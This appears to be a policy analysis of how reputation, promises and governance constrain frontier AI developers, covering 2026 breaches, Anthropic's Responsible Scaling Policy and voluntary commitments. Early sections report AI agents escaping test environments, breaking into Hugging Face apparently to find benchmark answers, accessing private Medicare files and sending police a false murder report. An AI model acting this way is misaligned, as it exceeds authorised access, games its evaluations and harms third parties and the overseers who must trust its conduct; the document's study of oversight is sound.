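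### What has to happen before a breach costs anything

A breach damages a developer's reputation only if someone notices it and traces it to the right company. The audience must also care about safety, have an alternative to the company, and remember the breach when it next chooses.

A weakness at any of these points reduces the loss. As an illustration, suppose a developer would lose £1 billion if every customer knew about a breach and left. Suppose also that outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing the breach and an 80% chance of then blaming the right company. Customers who account for 40% of the business care, half of these can easily switch, and half of those still remember the breach when their contracts come up for renewal. The expected loss is then £1 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or £40 million. Perfect detection would raise it only to £80 million.

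The breaches that came to light in the summer of 2026 let us examine these conditions in practice. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions instead of doing the task.

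Hugging Face noticed this breach itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI did. In June, an OpenAI agent got into private files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not notice. OpenAI found the breach in August and reported it in September through a low-level public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the formal notice.

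Outsiders may have missed many more incidents. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by mid-November. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK cautions that they do not mean the agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

Tracing a breach to the right company is hard without that company's own records. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did, but OpenAI had the logs of the test the intruder came from. Even after everyone agreed whose agents they were, they disagreed about what the company had done wrong. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the logs showed AI systems following instructions,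 not acting on their own. On that view, a breach counts more against the people who gave the instructions than against the company's ability to control its models.

A customer angry with OpenAI also had few obviously safer alternatives. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. Meta also found that its systems had broken into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October, Anthropic revealed that in July one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

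### Customers and investors

OpenAI's customers did not leave in large numbers. Its revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the July–September quarter, and ChatGPT had about 100 million paying users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

The incidents may still have had an effect. Revenue in the second quarter was about $6.7 billion, so if it would otherwise have grown by 55%, the incidents cost OpenAI around $330 million in a single quarter, a loss nobody could see in the headline figure. Many customers had also signed contracts before July, and some may leave when these expire. But the figures rule out a mass departure that would frighten a company into changing its conduct.

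Customers also had little selfish reason to leave, since the agents escaped during OpenAI's own research and not while working for them.

OpenAI's investors became more cautious. The company had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but closed the first $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, which was still 47% higher than its March valuation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the caution to worries about infrastructure spending and about new obstacles to building data centres after the American midterm elections, and does not mention the breaches.

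Before Anthropic's stock market listing, potential buyers had lowered their valuation of the company from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, a fall of 13% to 20%. OpenAI's valuation was 11% below its target, so investors do not seem to have singled OpenAI out. But both companies had disclosed breaches, so the comparison cannot show whether investors valued the whole industry lower because of the breaches.

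Anthropic sold its shares in November at $83 each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. About eleven weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it. That decision may have put off a few investors, but evidently many others still bought shares. A fund manager who read about it may well have concluded, as some officials in London did, that Anthropic was accommodating the American government. Because the company was exposed to American export controls, this might even have been reassuring.

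Shareholders can punish a developer for caution as well as for recklessness. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts said the demands of a stock market listing might cloud decisions that could lower the share price, such as delaying a risky model. A developer's reputation with investors depends partly on meeting its growth targets. If AISI asks it to postpone a launch, keeping its word to AISI might harm that reputation.

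OpenAI postponed its own listing until at least 2027. Altman cited safety concerns and told Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, that the company would not rush. OpenAI may have expected investors to ask hard questions about the breaches, but it also had other reasons to wait, including lawsuits and a falling market.

### Employees

A developer's researchers can leave for a rival, and they often know about problems that outsiders don't. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The resignation seems to have helped start a public debate about the speed of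 AI development, though its effect on what Anthropic builds is less clear. The same article mentions a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Employees can also put their jobs at risk by telling outsiders what they know. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.

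The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that some of them had set their messages to disappear. The researchers said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models in place until there was independent oversight.

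Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. But even if OpenAI's account is true, a researcher who saw colleagues lose their jobs would probably think harder before talking to AISI. That makes outsiders less likely to learn about a breach, which they must do before it can affect a developer's reputation.

NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold $232 billion of its shares. A researcher who publicly criticised the company's safety record could therefore make herself and her colleagues poorer, but once she has sold her shares, she can afford to resign.

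### Other governments

Governments responded most strongly, and many of them can punish developers in ways that AISI cannot. On 30 September the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, made public an industry inquiry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, noted that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed.

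On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for information about incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had brought no formal action against either company, and Infobae points out that an investigation is not an accusation.

The companies have probably already spent some money and attention on the inquiry. Anthropic warned investors that it might lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But the FTC protects American consumers and has no duty to enforce promises made to a British institute. The inquiry could also unintentionally discourage outside scrutiny. Both companies had used METR to analyse their incidents, and other evaluators may hesitate to take on such work if it could draw them into an investigation.

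Fifteen American states demanded transparency from OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November California sued the company for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state's attorney general.

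California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI defendants would together pay $400,000, about as much as OpenAI earned every five minutes in the third quarter. The court might count violations differently. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the penalties.

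The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to newsit.gr's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which cites Bloomberg's sources. The Commission's fines could be much larger than California's, but the AI Act has research exemptions, and the companies could argue that their tests qualify.

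White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they could choose whether to notify anyone.

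On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded to the Medicare breach by accepting the findings of a government review and announcing compulsory reporting and an AI safety regulator with significant penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the breach. Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

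### Did reputation change what developers did?

The developers took expensive steps after the breaches. OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It moved 25% of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. It also paused training of its most capable models and shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff employee-like access to its systems.

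Goswami (2026), in *OpenAI will tell us when the world is ending*, argued that transparency counts for a lot with investors and the public. If he is right, a developer can partly repair its reputation by disclosing more, and fear of a bad reputation gives it a reason to do so.

But the timing does not prove that reputation was the cause. A company whose agents had just broken into another business would want better security even if nobody else found out, since its own systems might be the next target. The steps followed legal threats as well as bad publicity. Reputation best explains the steps that mainly informed outsiders, such as commissioning and publishing an independent report.

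Concern for reputation can also lead a developer to hide breaches, because its reputation suffers only from those that people hear about. Suppose a developer discovers a breach that would cost it £20 million in lost business if it disclosed the breach and £50 million if someone else exposed it. If the chance of exposure is 30%, hiding the breach has an expected cost of £15 million, so the developer keeps quiet. It discloses the breach only if the chance is at least 40%.

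OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern to some extent. It acknowledged the Hugging Face breach within days, after the victim had announced it, but took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which nobody there had noticed. It did eventually tell the Australian government, which a company determined to conceal the breach would not have done, and sending the notice to a public inbox suggests confusion at least as much as strategy. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents would be stronger evidence of concealment if California proved it, although the two figures may count different kinds of event. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from a trial in which METR researchers assessed OpenAI's safety systems.

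Even a company with a strong motive to protect its reputation may not be able to. OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another escape and had tightened its security, but on 20 September another agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nobody stopped the run for another two hours.

### When the whole industry shares the blame

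OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be true, but the claim also helps OpenAI, because customers have no safety reason to switch if they think all developers are equally unsafe.

A shared reputation weakens each company's reason to be careful. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett (2002) called this the "reputation commons problem", by analogy with a shared pasture that each farmer has an incentive to overgraze. Suppose a serious breach would destroy £100 million of customers' goodwill, and a developer could prevent it by spending £60 million on safeguards. If customers would blame the right company, the safeguards save the developer £40 million. But if they would blame five companies equally, the breach costs the developer only £20 million, so it saves £40 million by not paying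 for safeguards. Its four rivals then lose £80 million between them, however careful they have been.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori analysed an extreme case in which members of a community cannot recognise one another. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone else, so cheating spreads until cooperation collapses. The prospect of this can keep patient people honest, because a cheat eventually suffers too. But the punishment also falls on innocent people, and in a large community it can take a long time to reach the person who started it.

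AI companies have shared some of the blame for the 2026 breaches. Coxon criticised both his own employer and OpenAI, and the FTC is investigating the whole industry, but California sued only OpenAI. Even the companies' leaders find it hard to compare themselves with their rivals. When an interviewer asked Altman in November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he answered, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing". A hospital choosing between two models has little chance of judging which company is safer if Altman can't.

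Companies that share a reputation have a reason to watch each other, as operators of nuclear power stations came to do. They may also welcome rules that bind their less careful rivals, which could be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory reporting in Australia.

AISI could make developers' reputations less collective by publishing comparable findings about each developer by name. A bank could then prefer the developer with the better record, so a company would gain something from being careful. The law merchant kept this kind of record, but he could write down an unpaid judgment without the cheat's cooperation. A developer that expected to do badly in AISI's comparison could withhold its next model. AISI could publish that refusal too, and customers who cared about safety would have reason to suspect that the model would have done badly, unless the developer could plausibly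 say that Washington had asked it to refuse.

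## What makes a promise credible

How much a developer's promise should change AISI's expectations depends on whether a developer with worse intentions would have promised the same thing.

### Cheap talk

A promise is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Suppose AISI thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. The developer then announces that it will test its models thoroughly. If AISI believes the announcement, it will speak well of the company to ministers, which is worth £5 million to either kind of developer. Both kinds therefore make the announcement, and AISI should still put the chance that the developer is careful at 50%. The announcement would be informative if only careful developers made it, but careless developers would copy it as soon as AISI began to believe it.

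The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. In an adaptation of their standard example, a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while AISI knows only that every value is equally likely. AISI wants the strength of its public warning to match the danger, and the developer wants the warning to be 0.1 weaker.

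The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure, because it would understate the danger if AISI believed its figures. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. AISI then issues a warning of 0.85 or 0.35, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is exactly at 0.7 wants a warning of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of 0.7 have no reason to lie. The dividing line is 0.5 plus twice the difference between the warnings the two sides want. If they differ by 0.25, the line reaches 1, so every developer gives the same report and AISI learns nothing.

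AISI can give some weight to what a developer tells it about a flaw that would let criminals steal the model, since both want it fixed. It should give much less weight to a promise that the developer would postpone a profitable launch.

### Signals and commitment devices

A costly signal is something a careful developer would do and a careless one would not. Suppose being believed is worth £20 million to a developer, and it can open its test records to outside scientists. Opening them costs a careful developer £5 million in staff time but a careless one £60 million, because the scientists would discover the tests it skipped. Only the careful developer opens its records, so AISI can tell the two apart. The signal works because the costs differ. If the cost were the same for both, either both would open their records or neither would, and AISI could not tell them apart.

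A commitment device changes what the developer will want to do later. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson applied similar reasoning to business, arguing that a company can make its promise credible by handing over a "hostage", something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word.

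Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that fails AISI's tests, but would gain £10 million by releasing one. It deposits £30 million with an independent trustee, who will give the money to charity if the developer is found to have broken the promise. If the chance of discovery is 50%, breaking the promise costs the developer an expected £15 million, so even a developer that cares only about money would keep it. The money should not go to AISI, because AISI would then profit from failing the model. Williamson warned that a party holding a pledged asset, or "hostage", may be tempted to seize it.

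An ordinary promise gives AISI grounds for complaint if the developer breaks it, as Hawley's account of commitment implies. It becomes a commitment device only if the developer would lose something by breaking it. If the device works, AISI doesn't need to know the developer's character, but it does need to know whether the developer could break the promise and still avoid that loss.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

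In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. It committed to pausing the development of more capable models, or delaying their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. It could loosen these restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. It also ruled out using its rivals' dangerous models to excuse its own.

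Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was a step towards a commitment device, because a company with money in reserve loses less by pausing. But nothing stopped Anthropic from spending the reserve.

By May 2025, Anthropic had qualified its position on rivals. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised to pause training if the required safeguards weren't ready. But Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower those requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

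Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and made the promise to pause depend on competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The grid compares what Anthropic promised to do if it lacked adequate safeguards for a highly capable model.

| Situation | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
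| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay until it has contained the risk or lost its lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

Several companies compete closely at the frontier, and the second row would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the safeguards of all of them, so the third row probably describes the situation it is most likely to face. "Highly capable" is a demanding threshold. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July.

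The April revision also made clear that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the company would "strongly consider" doing so. An outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, it had struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards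 alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model parameters as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It openly weakened its promise instead. This was more useful to AISI, which can plan around a change it knows about but might not notice if a promise became meaningless while its wording stayed the same.

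### A promise its maker can rewrite

One argument for letting developers revise their promises is that people in 2023 knew little about the models of 2026. A company that could never revise its safety policy might waste money on tests that no longer measured anything. A revisable promise can also change what a developer does while the promise is in force. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can at least test the filters.

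Anthropic also argues that a careful company that pauses alone may hand the lead to careless ones. Suppose the careful company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has an independent 5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is about 6.9% if both companies go ahead and 5% if the careful one pauses. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk above 6.9%, perhaps because the careful company can no longer do useful safety research or influence the rules. That could happen, but a company that uses this argument should explain why it expects so large an effect.

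Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If one careless company released a dangerous model, OpenAI might relax its safeguards, and Anthropic could then cite two rivals as reasons not to pause.

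A promise that depends on what rivals do can still be easier to believe than an unconditional one. If a developer would lose £1 billion by pausing alone, £50 million by pausing alongside its rivals, and £100 million in business by breaking a promise to do either, it would keep only the promise to pause alongside its rivals. This is perhaps the best defence of version 3.0. But it leaves AISI without a credible promise for a race with a careless rival, and the situation that the credible promise covers may never arise.

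Critics object that a promise is only a statement of present intention if its maker can rewrite it. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy largely supports this objection. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. If AISI reported that a model had failed its tests, Anthropic could publish a new policy the next day that allowed the release.

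A promise would be more credible if the developer had to give notice before changing it. Suppose fixing a dangerous model takes four months, and releasing it unfixed would earn the developer an extra £10 million for each of those months. If the developer can change its promise overnight, it gains up to £40 million. If it must give three months' notice, it can release the model only one month before the fix would be ready, so it gains only £10 million, and AISI has three months to object. The developer could still revise its policy as it learns more, but it would gain much less from changing the policy to allow a particular launch.

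The law provides only a partial remedy. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework, but Anthropic says it deals with such laws in separate compliance documents. Anthropic could therefore break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law.

Anthropic has replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals and grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to be at least as good as its paid outside testers at finding ways around its weapons filters. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), met the goal on 6 October. Anyone can check the deadline, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. The record is modest evidence that Anthropic finishes safety research it has announced, but such research doesn't require it to give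 up a launch.

### What a delay reveals

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Giving up a launch is expensive, so the decision looks like a costly signal. How much AISI should learn from it depends on what a careless developer would have done. Suppose AISI begins with a 50% chance that OpenAI is careful, and expects a careful developer to shelve such a model 90% of the time. If a careless developer would shelve it 10% of the time, AISI's estimate rises to 90%. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and another had escaped during training eight days before the Journal's report. After that, even a careless developer might fear that another escape could lead to lawsuits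 and lost customers. If a careless developer would have shelved the model 60% of the time, AISI's estimate rises only to 60%.

Shelving the model was also not a commitment device, since OpenAI remained free to release it later.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models and postponing the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote of "costly delays" but described the six-week postponement as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

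A precautionary delay is probably the better signal, because a careless company has little reason to wait when nothing has gone wrong. But Anthropic also used the time to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft, which a company that cared only about profit would want too. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after its stock market debut. Announcing it just before the shares went on sale might have cost the company more, and would have been stronger evidence.

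Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when it had no choice. If a company had no choice, even a large sacrifice isn't evidence that it would keep a promise voluntarily.

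Amodei also describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Turning down a better-paid job would be a costly signal of what a recruit values, but a recruit gives up nothing by naming one reason rather than another.

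### Companies that try to bind themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some control to bodies that are meant to put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the public interest as well as shareholders. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) think that such a company can easily use its public purpose as a pretext, and that who chooses the directors matters more.

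Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns special shares that let it appoint some directors and, in time, a majority. But the trustees do not normally decide on releases. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy judge whether the risks are acceptable and then inform the board and the trust. They need both bodies' approval only if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. This approval requirement gives the trust a real check in the third row of the grid, where Anthropic makes no promise to delay. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

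The trust could stop any other dangerous release only if the trustees learned of the danger in time, the directors they had appointed were willing to overrule the chief executive, and the shareholders left the trust's powers alone. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change those powers without the trustees' consent. This protects the company against incompetent trustees, but it also lets the people who would profit from a release weaken the body that might prevent it. Before relying on the trust, a regulator should check whether the stock market listing changed the required majorities.

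A board can also have a power that it cannot use in practice. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, a major investor, quickly moved to hire him and his co-founder Greg Brockman. The board could not make the staff stay, and many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have followed the two men. Altman was back within about a week, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

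OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, on terms it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. This power is more direct than any Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI would also find it hard to drop the terms quietly, because public officials negotiated them. But the foundation's and the company's boards began with almost the same members. The foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so halting an important launch could cost it billions of dollars.

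Such a committee depends on what employees tell it. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that OpenAI's chief executive appointed the company's internal safety advisers, and that its framework didn't protect them from removal. The board relied on these advisers for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposes that the board ratify their appointments, protect them from dismissal and pay for their work from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, so its remaining staff might value that protection.

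Foundations own many companies in Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that foundation-owned companies generally perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk, though there is less evidence about how they treat the public. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because a Danish brewery doesn't need to raise tens of billions of dollars to keep up with competitors.

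They also suggest that governments could insist on appointing a few directors or board observers. A British observer at Anthropic could learn of a failed test or a planned change to the safety policy in time to object. The observer would have no vote, so this would strengthen AISI's voice without giving it a sanction. An American company would have to agree to this, unless Parliament made it a condition of selling models in Britain.

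## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

A company can easily change its own safety policy, but a promise to a government should be somewhat harder to drop, because the company would have to explain itself to that government. Frontier developers have made three main sets of promises to governments: to the White House in 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. No law required any company to make these promises or to keep them, so the companies' record is some of the best evidence of what a regulator without sanctions can expect from them.

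### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what each model could and could not do, to research risks to society, and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

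The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release its best model yet without having committed to test it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. This covered such releases but still left out a new model slightly weaker than the company's best, however many people used it. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

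Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check so far in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately assessed each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The company earned a point if they found enough evidence. When they disagreed, the whole team discussed the case and settled on a score.

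The grid shows the scores in the published version of the study.

| Company | Share of the 30 indicators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 52% in the first version of the study. In the published version, it is 53% in the results and 54% in the abstract. Microsoft's score fell by three indicators between the versions, and Anthropic's and Google's fell by one each. These changes give some idea of how much judgement the scoring required.

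The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The published text also gives an average of 22.9%, but this cannot be right because the other five companies each earned at most two of the three points, so the average could not exceed 21%. Companies did little better on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%.

Of the 16 companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with a government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of today's American testing centre, examine their models directly. The other 14 could not show that they had kept this promise, which testing institutes depend on more than any other.

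### What the scores can and cannot measure

Wang and colleagues gave companies no credit for compliance they did not disclose. The companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details from potential thieves. A score of zero may therefore mean that a company did nothing to comply, or only that it did not disclose what it did.

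A company's silence about how it protects its model weights is still only weak evidence that it protects them badly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company that protects its weights properly has a 40% chance of publishing convincing evidence, and one that does not has a 10% chance of publishing equally convincing evidence. If AISI initially thought a company was equally likely to be either kind, silence would lower its estimate of good protection from 50% to 40%, while published evidence would raise it to 80%.

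The scores can also be too generous, because they rely on what companies say they do. A company that describes strict controls on access to its model weights gets the point even if its engineers ignore them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step when the company's other practices worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

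The highest average score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies scored full marks despite making no models that produce either. Leaving out those companies' labelling points would lower the overall average from about 53% to 50%. The overall average also includes seven indicators for public reporting and only three for the security of model weights, although stolen weights could do far more damage than an omission in a public report.

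The two researchers agreed on 76% of the pairs before any discussion. Two people who each awarded half the points at random would have agreed on 50%, so 76% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. AISI would struggle to embarrass a company by saying it had broken its word if two careful readers with the same documents disagreed about this in almost a quarter of cases.

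The study is therefore a better measure of how much an outsider can confirm than of how the companies behaved. This is still useful to a regulator with no power to demand documents, which is in much the same position as the researchers.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies signed later.

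The main promise was more precise than anything in the White House text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

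Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them were among the 16 original signatories. The six signatories not on METR's list included Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

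Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft framework by the deadline, and the draft applied to models the company had not yet begun to develop. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that date, and published the final framework in August 2025. Neither xAI nor the companies that had published no framework faced any consequences.

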